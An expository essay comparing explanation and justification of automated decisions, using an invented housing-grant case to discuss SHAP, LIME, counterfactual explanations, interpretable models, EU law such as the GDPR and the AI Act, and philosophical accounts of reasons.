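# Explaining how an automated decision was made and justifying why it departs from precedent or human judgement

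## What is being asked when a decision is questioned

Banks, employers and public offices use statistical models to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. People who lose out often ask for reasons, and two fields bear on what they should be told. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, develops methods for showing how a model arrived at its output. Legal theory has studied for much longer how judges and officials defend their decisions, especially when they depart from an earlier case or a colleague's judgement. Both fields use the words "reason", "explanation" and "justification", but they often mean different things by them.

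An invented case shows the differences. An office uses a model to help it award emergency housing grants. The model scores each application, and a score of 0.5 is needed to succeed. One applicant has children and an eviction notice, which both favour a grant, but she also has savings above 2,000 euros, which count against her. The model scores her 0.42 and the office refuses. Earlier, a human officer gave a grant to someone with an eviction notice and the same savings but no children.

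If she writes to the office and asks why, her question could mean several things. She may want to know what produced the 0.42, or why it is right to refuse her when she has children and is about to lose her home. Or she may be asking why the office turned her down after paying someone with a weaker claim, or why the model refused her when a housing officer would have said yes.

An answer to one of these questions usually does not answer the others. Suppose the office replies that her savings put her score below the cutoff. That may accurately describe the calculation, but it does not explain why savings of that size should outweigh an eviction, or why an earlier applicant with the same savings received a grant. Suppose the office replies instead that the grants are for people who cannot pay for a move themselves. That is a reason to refuse her, perhaps a good one, but it may have played no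 part in the model's calculation, and it does not explain the earlier grant either.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of what actually produced a decision. A justification is an account of why a decision is right or acceptable under some standard, whether or not it describes how the decision came about. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction and illustrates it with a bank that tells a loan applicant his income is below the threshold for covering the monthly instalments. He can believe this and still ask why the threshold is set at that level. To justify the refusal, the bank has to add, for instance, that its credit policy protects borrowers from debts they cannot carry, and that the threshold is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines.

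A justification does not have to describe how a decision was made, so it can cite a norm that nobody had in mind when building the system, as long as the results comply with it. It can also be insincere. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it hires locally to support the local economy, but the address may be serving as a proxy for wealth or ethnicity. If so, the company's statement is false as an explanation but harder to dismiss as a justification, since supporting the local economy might be a respectable aim whoever invokes it. Much of the dispute over what automated decisions require is about whether a respectable aim is enough to justify a decision when it was not the real aim.

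Researchers also disagree about what makes a justification succeed. According to Tajouri and colleagues, the computer scientists Hénin and Le Métayer hold that a justification must appeal to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues think an external norm is unnecessary and ask instead whether the person affected can reasonably accept the reasons. If Hénin and Le Métayer are right, the housing office can justify its refusal by citing a valid regulation, even if the applicant thinks little of it. If Tajouri and colleagues are right, citing the regulation may not be enough. Their account seems closer to what people want from an answer, but people may accept a well-chosen pretext more readily than the truth.

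Appeals against decisions by Parcoursup, the platform that matches French school leavers with university courses, illustrate the gap between the two kinds of answer. Regional education authorities receive around 23,000 of these appeals a year, and rejected applicants tend to get standardised replies. Tajouri and colleagues interpret the applicants as objecting mainly because they believe a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, not because they dispute that the system is lawful. Information about the algorithm's design does not address that complaint. They base this interpretation on complaints from parents and professors rather than a count of what the appeals said, so it is better evidence that the mismatch exists than of how common it is.

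Some writers do not fully separate explanation from justification. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, an influential report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, say that people who want a decision explained generally mean "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome", but in the next sentence define an explanation as a description of the process that led from inputs to conclusion. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, treat explanation as one part of justification. An explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification adds why the decision is right and just. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, by contrast, treat justification as a kind of explanation that cites a purpose instead of a mechanism.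 Their example is a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can justify the stop as lawful and safe without describing how the software turned camera images into braking.

If explanation is part of justification, nobody can fully justify the housing refusal without knowing what drove the score. If justification is instead a kind of explanation, an office with a duty to explain might meet that duty by defending the outcome without revealing how the model works. European legislation does not settle the question. Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, defines "explanation".

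### Reasons that move and reasons that favour

Philosophers of action draw a parallel distinction, which writers on AI now borrow. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved the person to act. In Jonathan Dancy's view, the labels mark two questions we can ask about a reason, whether it is any good and whether anyone acted on it, rather than two sorts of reason.

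The same fact can therefore be both a reason for an action and the person's own reason for taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. If she is corrupt and acts because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the obesity argument is just as strong, but it isn't why she acted. Her motive matters in deciding whether to keep her in office, but not in assessing the tax.

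The same entry uses Othello to show that even this division leaves something out. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her supposed infidelity cannot be a reason in favour of anything. The fact that he *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing. Similarly, an officer who misreads savings of 2,100 euros as 21,000 and refuses a grant acts on the belief that the applicant is comfortably off. The misreading explains the refusal, but no officer would offer it as a ground.

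So an explanation can contain much more than motivating reasons. For a person's decision it may include haste or a misreading, and for a model's it may include the training data and the weight of each input. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside a model counts as a motivating reason. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that it is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model, one too complex for people to follow, could amount to taking something as a reason. The paper cites Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, as holding the opposite view.

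Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this distinction to say that an effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons, while an effective justification needs only normative reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), however, in a passage quoted in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, write that administrative law focuses on motivating reasons, which they define as factors that count in favour of a conclusion *and* that the decision-maker actually considered. This test is more demanding than either condition alone, because the housing office would have to show both that the applicant's savings are a good ground for refusal and that it actually refused on that ground.

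### Reaching a conclusion and defending it

In the philosophy of science, Reichenbach (1938) drew a related distinction in *Experience and Prediction* between how a thinker finds a theorem, which he called the context of discovery, and how the thinker presents it to a public, which he called the context of justification. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps. Psychologists study thinking as it happens, while epistemologists study a tidied version in which each step supports the next, even if nobody actually thought that way.

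Reichenbach held that a reconstruction must correspond to the person's actual thinking, not just be a tidy argument. He thought that people who see their own ideas reconstructed feel they understand what they meant for the first time. It is easy to overlook this condition when applying the distinction to automated decisions. If a housing office writes the grounds for an output of 0.42 after the event, there may be no thinker who could recognise them as their own.

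The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to judges in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He imagined a scientist who writes a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces it as a vaccine against cancer. How the scientist chose the formula is a separate question from whether it protects anyone. Likewise, a judge may arrive at a result by hunch, but before deciding the case she must be able to show that the result follows from a legal rule and that the rule is itself defensible. Wasserstrom hoped the distinction would settle an old dispute between formalists and American legal realists. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) recounts that he took the formalists, who stressed deduction from rules, to be studying justification, and the realists, who stressed hunches, to be studying discovery.

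The vaccine comparison makes the distinction look slightly clearer than it is. The result of a clinical trial doesn't depend on where the formula came from, and patients have no grounds to complain if it was drawn from a hat. But no trial can show whether a housing refusal was correct, so people can only argue about it further. And an applicant who was refused because someone drew her file from a hat could object to that method, even if a good case for refusing her turned up later.

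Silveira worries instead that both terms cover too much. He separates the reasons, acts and processes on each side, which makes six categories where Wasserstrom had two. The most useful distinction is between the reasons that led a judge to her conclusion and others that she found afterwards and thought good enough. A published judgment may give either kind, and a reader cannot tell which from the word "justification". Silveira also notes that a judge has to convince herself before she convinces anyone else, and he counts this private justifying as part of how she reaches the decision. The search for a defence can change the outcome, as when an officer drafts a refusal, finds that she cannot defend it and awards the grant instead.

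### Why this case and not that one

The applicant's complaint about the earlier grant needs separate treatment, because it is a request for a comparison. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make room for it. Their governing principle is that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. To do that, they say, it should be able to answer at least one of these questions:

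- Which inputs mattered most to the outcome?
- If one particular input had been different, would the outcome have been different too?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

Current methods already aim at the first two. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, and a counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the result. The comparison instead tests whether a decision-maker is consistent. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a bank may properly consider income, and even treat it as decisive, but should not rely on it to different degrees in apparently similar cases. They also list such discrepancies among the grounds for suspecting an error and demanding an explanation.

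"At least one" is a modest requirement. The housing office could meet it by naming savings as the main factor, without mentioning the earlier grant. If it did compare the two cases, it would find that the only recorded difference between the applicants is that the refused one has children, which favours her. So no recorded fact about the applicants can justify the different outcomes. Either the cause is something the file does not show, or the officer and the model weigh the same facts differently.

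Even a complete account of that cause would answer only part of her complaint. When she asks "Why did my case come out differently?", she may be asking what caused the difference or what justifies it. Telling her that the model gives savings more weight than the officer did explains only the cause. To justify the difference, the office would have to say why the heavier weight is right, or why the earlier grant was a mistake.

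It also matters whether the refusal departs from a precedent or from the human outcome. A precedent is an earlier decided case that bears on how a new one should be decided, and the office can find it in its files. The human outcome is the decision an officer made or would have made in the same case. No officer decided this applicant's case, so the office would have to estimate what one would have decided, and two officers might disagree.

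Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, suggest why technical methods so often miss what the person wanted to know. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, they argue that why-questions call for contrastive answers, which explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. They found that most work in explainable AI instead produced a simplified model that approximates the complicated one. An expert who knows where the approximation holds can use it to work out contrastive answers. A layperson who receives it as the explanation may be misled, because it can be accurate near her own case and wrong further off. The answer also has to address the right contrast. Explaining why the housing applicant was refused rather than accepted may not explain why the applicant was refused when an earlier one was accepted.

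### Four views of what the office owes

One view is that the office must disclose the procedure that actually produced the 0.42, since reasons that played no part in the refusal do not explain it. A second view is that what matters is whether good reasons support the decision, even if nobody can trace how the model reached it. Babic and colleagues hold this view, as do Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) in *All you need is…. justification*. A third is that the office owes the applicant no more for the model's refusal than it would owe her for an officer's. This fits the recommendation of Doshi-Velez and colleagues that AI systems should for now meet a similar standard to people. On the last view, whether the refusal is justified depends on its fit with earlier decisions, so the office must either follow the earlier grant or point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

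## The view that the actual procedure must be disclosed

Supporters of disclosure argue that the housing applicant has no practical way to contest the refusal until she knows what produced it. They can argue this without thinking that knowing how the model arrived at 0.42 would show that the refusal was right.

The model may rely on something the office has no right to consider. Even if the office kept ethnicity out of the data, the model could still pick it up from applicants' addresses. Nobody would find out if the office explained a refusal only by saying that grants are for people who cannot pay for a move. Similarly, if a clerk records an applicant's savings of 1,400 euros as 2,400, the applicant will probably check the figure only if the office tells her that savings decided the case. Knowing this would also help her plan, for instance by using some of her savings to pay off rent arrears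 before she applies again.

The worry about data errors is realistic. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She points out that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the completed surveys will contain an error (about 73%, if there are exactly 130 entries and mistakes are independent). Rudin reports that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

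The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the argument a moral basis in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to represent and pursue their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid. For example, someone facing eviction cannot take her application to a rival housing office. She thinks institutions should go beyond disclosing the procedure and owe people the reasons behind their rules as well as an account of how the rules led to the decision.

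It is less obvious what an account of the procedure should look like. The office could send the applicant the model's code and parameters, which would be accurate but of no use to her. Researchers have therefore developed methods that describe part of what a model does in a form people can read.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

The best-known method of feature attribution is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. SHAP treats each fact about the applicant as a player and the model's score as the winnings.

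The calculation begins with no facts about the applicant at all. At that point the best available figure is the model's average score across applicants, say 0.55. SHAP then reveals her facts one at a time and records how far the average moves at each step. The order matters, because savings may count for more or less once the eviction notice is on the table. So SHAP goes through every possible order and averages the movements. For an input *i*, the result is:

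φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term v(S) is the average score when the model is given only the inputs in *S*. The second bracket is the change in that score when *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The sum runs over every possible *S*.

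The housing model has three inputs, which gives six orders. Suppose that savings above 2,000 euros lower the average score by 0.31 if they come before the eviction notice and by 0.25 if they come after it, whether or not the model already has the fact about children. The notice comes first in half of the orders, so the value for savings is −0.28. If the same procedure gives +0.05 for children and +0.10 for the eviction notice, the full breakdown is:

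0.55 + 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.28 = 0.42

The parts always add up to the model's score. The applicant can see that her savings lowered her score by 0.28, nearly twice as much as her children and the eviction notice together raised it. If she doesn't have that much in savings, she knows what to dispute.

Still, the figure of −0.28 is an average, so it does not show that savings count for less when someone faces eviction. If the office calculated the starting average from a different set of applicants, the contributions could also change even though the model had not. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Three inputs give eight sets and 130 give more than 10³⁹, so software usually estimates the values for models with many inputs.

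An office can also summarise the model as a whole. One way, as Tajouri and colleagues explain, is to average the size of each input's SHAP value over many cases, ignoring its sign. A regulator could use these averages to check whether, say, postcode has a large influence on housing grants, but they would tell the applicant less about her own refusal.

Neither version deals with the earlier grant. The office could run the earlier application through the model and would probably get an even lower score, since that applicant had no children. But an officer decided that case, and breaking down the model's score cannot show what the officer was thinking.

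### Imitating the model near one case

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the original model with a simpler one, called a surrogate. To explain the housing refusal, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of the application, perhaps with lower savings or no eviction notice, and get the original model's score for each. It would then fit a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies most like the real one. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation.

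Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant who has a low income, two recent defaults and a poor credit history. Their surrogate calculates risk as 0.7 times recent defaults, minus 0.3 times income, plus 0.2 times age. This suggests that the bank refused the loan mainly because of the defaults. The formula does not include credit history. It may have made little difference in cases like this one, or it may have been left out to keep the surrogate simple, but the applicant cannot tell which.

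A surrogate can also get the shape of a rule wrong. Suppose the housing model lowers the score sharply once savings pass 2,000 euros and otherwise ignores the amount. A surrogate that fits a straight line to the scores would show every 100 euros making a small difference. An applicant with 2,300 euros might then spend 100 hoping to improve her score, but the score would not change.

Rudin thinks this problem is unavoidable. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, the office could use the surrogate instead. So a surrogate that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and Rudin concludes that people cannot trust either the explanation or the model behind it. This conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, since engineers can learn a lot from an approximation that is usually right. The errors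 are a more serious problem for the applicant, who has only one case and cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong about it.

A surrogate that always matches a model's output may still use different inputs. Rudin notes that most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly accurately by using race. A defendant would then be told that being black raised his predicted risk of arrest, although race was never an input to the model. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through age and criminal record. Outsiders cannot easily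 check, because its maker keeps the formula secret.

This example raises a difficulty for anyone who wants disclosure in order to find forbidden grounds, because a surrogate may include a forbidden ground that the model does not use or leave out one that it does.

An accurate explanation can also fit opposite outcomes equally well. Rudin shows two heat maps of the areas an image classifier relied on in a photograph of a dog. One supposedly explains why the picture might show a Siberian husky, and the other why it might show a flute. They look almost the same because they show which areas the network used but not how it used them. Naming savings as the main factor in the housing refusal has the same weakness, since the earlier applicant had the same savings and got the grant.

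### Changing the facts

Counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017, do not use a surrogate model. Software runs altered versions of the application through the real model and looks for the one closest to the original that crosses the cutoff. In the housing case, suppose the applicant would have scored 0.74 if her savings had been below 2,000 euros and everything else had stayed the same. The office can then tell her that she would have received the grant with savings below that amount.

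This answer is faithful in a limited sense, because it reports what the model does with a slightly different application. The counterfactual shows that lower savings would have raised the score by 0.32, while SHAP put the effect of savings at −0.28. Both figures are correct, but they rest on different comparisons. The counterfactual compares the applicant with someone who is identical except for having lower savings. SHAP compares her savings with those of applicants in general, some of whom also have more than 2,000 euros, and averages over the different orders in which features can be added.

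*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes counterfactual methods that look only for changes a person could actually make. Someone who is 55 cannot become 50 to get a loan, but may be able to cancel a credit card. Advice of this kind is more useful to the applicant, but it may hide forbidden grounds for the decision. If age was decisive, she may have a discrimination claim, and advice about her credit cards would not tell her so. Usually, any of several changes would reverse a decision, and the organisation chooses which to mention.

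The counterfactual makes the earlier grant more puzzling to the housing applicant. She now knows that she would have been paid if her savings had been below 2,000 euros, but also that an earlier applicant with savings above that amount was paid.

### Models that people can read directly

Because of the problems with surrogates, Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An interpretable model is restricted to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum with few terms. The explanation is faithful because it is the model itself.

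The housing office could, for example, use a points sheet. An eviction notice adds two points, having children adds one, savings above 2,000 euros subtract four, and anyone with zero or more gets a grant. The applicant scores −1. She can check the sum and see what the sheet leaves out, such as illness. Rudin thinks such omissions matter in court. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this.

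One objection to requiring simple models is that they make worse predictions. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, the bioethicist Peter Douglas (2025) accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but would still restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable ones. Rudin argues that there is usually no trade-off when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped far more, because it led the team to correct faults in the data.

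Rudin also says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box. That is one researcher's experience, though a broad one, and it is more persuasive for housing grants than for medical images, where she accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy. The office would struggle to show that it needed anything more complicated than a points sheet for a decision based on savings, children and an eviction notice.

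The applicant can even use the sheet to work out how the earlier case would have scored. An eviction notice and savings above 2,000 euros add up to −2, so the earlier applicant would have been refused too. She now knows that the sheet is consistent and that the officer did not follow the same rule. An interpretable model meets the objection that an explanation may misdescribe the actual procedure, but she still doesn't know why savings should subtract four points rather than two.

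### European rights to an explanation

European law comes close to adopting the disclosure view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises, and a public housing office would probably rely on the last. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

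These duties can apply to a company that produces a score even if another company formally makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court feared a gap in legal protection if only the bank's final step counted. By the same reasoning, the housing office may not be able to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever the model recommends.

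In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal hard to understand.

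The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Its reasoning resembles the practical argument for disclosure. People have a right to contest automated decisions, and they cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons that led to them. A plausible defence of the refusal, written afterwards and unrelated to how the score was produced, would not satisfy the Court's test, because it would not describe what was "actually" applied.

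But the Court did not require full disclosure. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended giving the woman the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. So a counterfactual may sometimes be enough, even though it reveals very little of the procedure. The Court did not discuss surrogates. A company that relied on one would presumably have to show that the surrogate describes the procedure applied to the customer, not just a similar one.

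The judgment also limits companies' use of trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

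Two parts of the case resemble the housing applicant's question about the earlier grant. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the favourable score it had sent the woman and the assessment that led to her refusal. Both results were about her, however, so this does not establish a right to have one's treatment compared with someone else's. The expert had also recommended disclosing a list of scores produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, to check that the company's account was accurate. If a check like this requires other people's data, the authority or court has to weigh their privacy against the applicant's right of access. Such a list might help show that an organisation applied its rule consistently, but it would not oblige the organisation to justify the rule.

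Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. According to Górski, when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski wants courts to read this as a right to legal justification too, but the provision's wording is about how the assessment works.

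The AI Act adds a right that covers some decisions in which people play a larger part. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if they are not fully automated. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, which is why Górski thinks credit scoring falls under the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are on the high-risk list, so the housing model would probably qualify.

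For now, though, Article 86 has little practical effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not postpone the article, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Commission acknowledged in its slides on the proposal, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that Article 86 might therefore already apply without there being anybody for it to bind. The final law kept this arrangement. Until December 2027, the housing applicant will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, and her rights there depend on whether the refusal counts as fully automated.

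## The view that good reasons matter and the procedure does not

The housing office could tell the applicant everything European law entitles her to know without telling her whether it should refuse people who have an eviction notice and savings like hers. Babic and colleagues think this is the question that matters. They think people can claim a justification rather than an explanation. An office may rely on a model that nobody can explain, as long as the model is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

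### The argument

According to Babic and colleagues, someone who asks for an explanation expects to hear the motivating reason, which is what moved the decision-maker. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot supply this for a black-box model, because these methods only build an approximation after the event. The result is a rationalisation, and it is also a poor normative reason because the software that produced it does not search for morally relevant considerations. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, draws on the philosophy of explanation to reach a similar view, that what people have good reason to want from an explanation is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

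This part of the argument does not apply to models that people can read directly. Babic and colleagues approve of these models. Their only objection is that such models are often unavailable for images, genetic data or health records.

Babic and colleagues then argue that trust does not depend on understanding. Patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding does not guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the proper factors but reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would stop trusting it. But that is also a reason to want to understand it, because such a small penalty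 would be hard to spot from the results alone, and anyone who read the algorithm would see it at once.

The main analogy comes from the courts. In many American federal appeals, the appeal court accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. It assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved her, even if she is a former prosecutor who tends to side with the police. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act include wetlands, her personal wish to protect wetlands makes her reading no more or less persuasive. Babic and colleagues make an exception, in a footnote, for evidence that the judge took a bribe.

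Proponents of this view conclude that if courts can accept a judge's decision without examining her thought process, people can accept a model's decision without examining its internal workings. In both cases, they argue, people need to assess whether normative reasons support the decision.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues illustrate this with Tom, a patient who wants to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They would ask how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They would ask this instead of approximating the model, and would also ask whether the system respects limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as not considering race or religion.

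Babic and colleagues then describe a queue that would fail this test. The first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the next 50 go to Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see what could justify his position, and they reach this judgement without knowing anything about the model.

But they also consider the possible defence that someone drew the places at random. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, though not normally for organs. If a lottery can ever justify a result, it matters whether there really was one. A fair draw would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody would believe that defence here. If the queue were less lopsided, the list alone might fit both a fair lottery and a model that tracks race.

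Babic and colleagues accept that a justification can appeal to the process, the outcomes or both, so their view is less dismissive of procedure than it first appears. They do, however, consider an account of the model's inner workings unnecessary.

In another of their examples, a health service treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but the justification may fail if the service's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true would still require comparing the model's errors across the two groups, but not tracing its calculations.

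### What people can use

Some evidence suggests that technical explanations do not help the people who receive them. Górski describes a study in which lawyers saw texts with the passages most relevant to an AI system's classification marked. They were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. In a study of tax law, lawyers found the output of explanation methods completely unlike the material they normally handled. Other work found that explanations needed instructions for use. Górski co-wrote the two studies of lawyers, and his summary gives no figures, so they show that the difficulty exists but not how common it is.

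Physicians seem to have similar preferences. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) discusses CheXplain, a prototype that helps physicians read chest X-rays. Its designers found that physicians often wanted information from outside the image, such as the patient's history or how common a diagnosis is, rather than an account of how the system processed the pixels.

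This supports part of the argument, that an explanation designed for engineers is often a poor answer for anyone else. But people may still have a use for the true reason for a decision when someone states it plainly. The housing applicant needs no training to understand that the office recorded her savings incorrectly. The physicians were also using a system to help someone else, so they had no decision about themselves to contest.

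### What a justification has to contain

Górski would give people a legal justification instead. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert. A Polish court is not bound by the expert's opinion, and it cannot justify its judgment simply by reporting that the expert decided the matter. Górski likewise expects the bank to set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and to connect them in an argument that the customer and the supervisory authorities can follow. He also cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which people should learn which categories of data were used and why they are pertinent, how the organisation built any profile and why it is relevant, and how the profile contributed to the decision about them.

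By this standard, the housing office would have to cite the grant rules, state what it believes about the applicant's circumstances, and argue that someone with her savings can afford to move. It could not just tell her that the model scored her 0.42.

In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield puts more weight on the difference between valid and invalid reasons. A lender may refuse a loan because it expects to lose money on it, but not because of the applicant's race or because a loan officer used the application as a chip in a poker game and lost. Scanning the officer's brain during the decision might produce a true causal account, but it would not tell the applicant whether the refusal was acceptable. Hadfield thinks current explainable AI gives people detail they cannot use and does not connect it to the rules that govern the decision. She is exploring a licensing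 scheme in which organisations could deploy an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions.

Hénin and Le Métayer treat justification as part of a process in which people can contest a decision. Their framework, Algocate, lets users question a system and receive tailored answers that refer to norms. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this kind of exchange with a loan application. A bank refuses the loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of his income, and cites a rule against excessive debt. He replies that he has just found a permanent job. The bank answers that it has to apply the same limit to everyone. He now has a reason he can dispute, either by arguing that the rule should take account of his new job or by challenging the rule itself.

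Tajouri and colleagues develop a broader framework from two thinkers. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, distinguished several forms of rational action, including one that aims at agreement through argument. The legal theorist Chaïm Perelman held that an argument succeeds when it wins the reasoned assent of its audience. From these ideas they derive four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification:

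| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | An accurate account of how the system works | An argument that it meets scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that guided its design | An argument that it complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had that norm in mind |
| Expressive | The values that shaped the designers' choices | An appeal to values the recipient shares |
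| Communicative | A dialogue that helps the recipient understand | A dialogue that tests whether the decision is legitimate |

Tajouri and colleagues use the framework to diagnose the failures of Parcoursup, the French university admissions platform. The education ministry explains how the algorithm works, but applicants want advice about which courses to list. The ministry also praises the matching as efficient, while families complain that nobody will speak to them. Tajouri and colleagues think dialogue is the most promising remedy, but it would take a lot of work, since a single department can receive between 500 and 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period.

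### Justifying the system instead of each decision

Justifying the whole system once would be less work than justifying each decision. In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) propose that an organisation publish its algorithm's goals, a measure of how far the algorithm achieves them, and the evidence behind that measure. They draw on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, which holds that a fair procedure can make its results fair. On their view, if the goals are justifiable, the algorithm achieves them to a justifiable degree, and the organisation uses it consistently, then all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on mistaken predictions.

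Suppose the housing model correctly identifies whether the applicant can afford to move in 900 of 1,000 applications, and the office can justify this level of accuracy. On Loi and colleagues' view, the office has treated the other 100 applicants justly too, even if some lose their homes because of the errors. That may be right about errors that nobody could have predicted, but it is less convincing when an applicant can point to the mistake in her own file.

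Gillis and Simons also argue that scrutinizing whole systems does more for accountability than giving technical explanations to isolated individuals. They say the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom.

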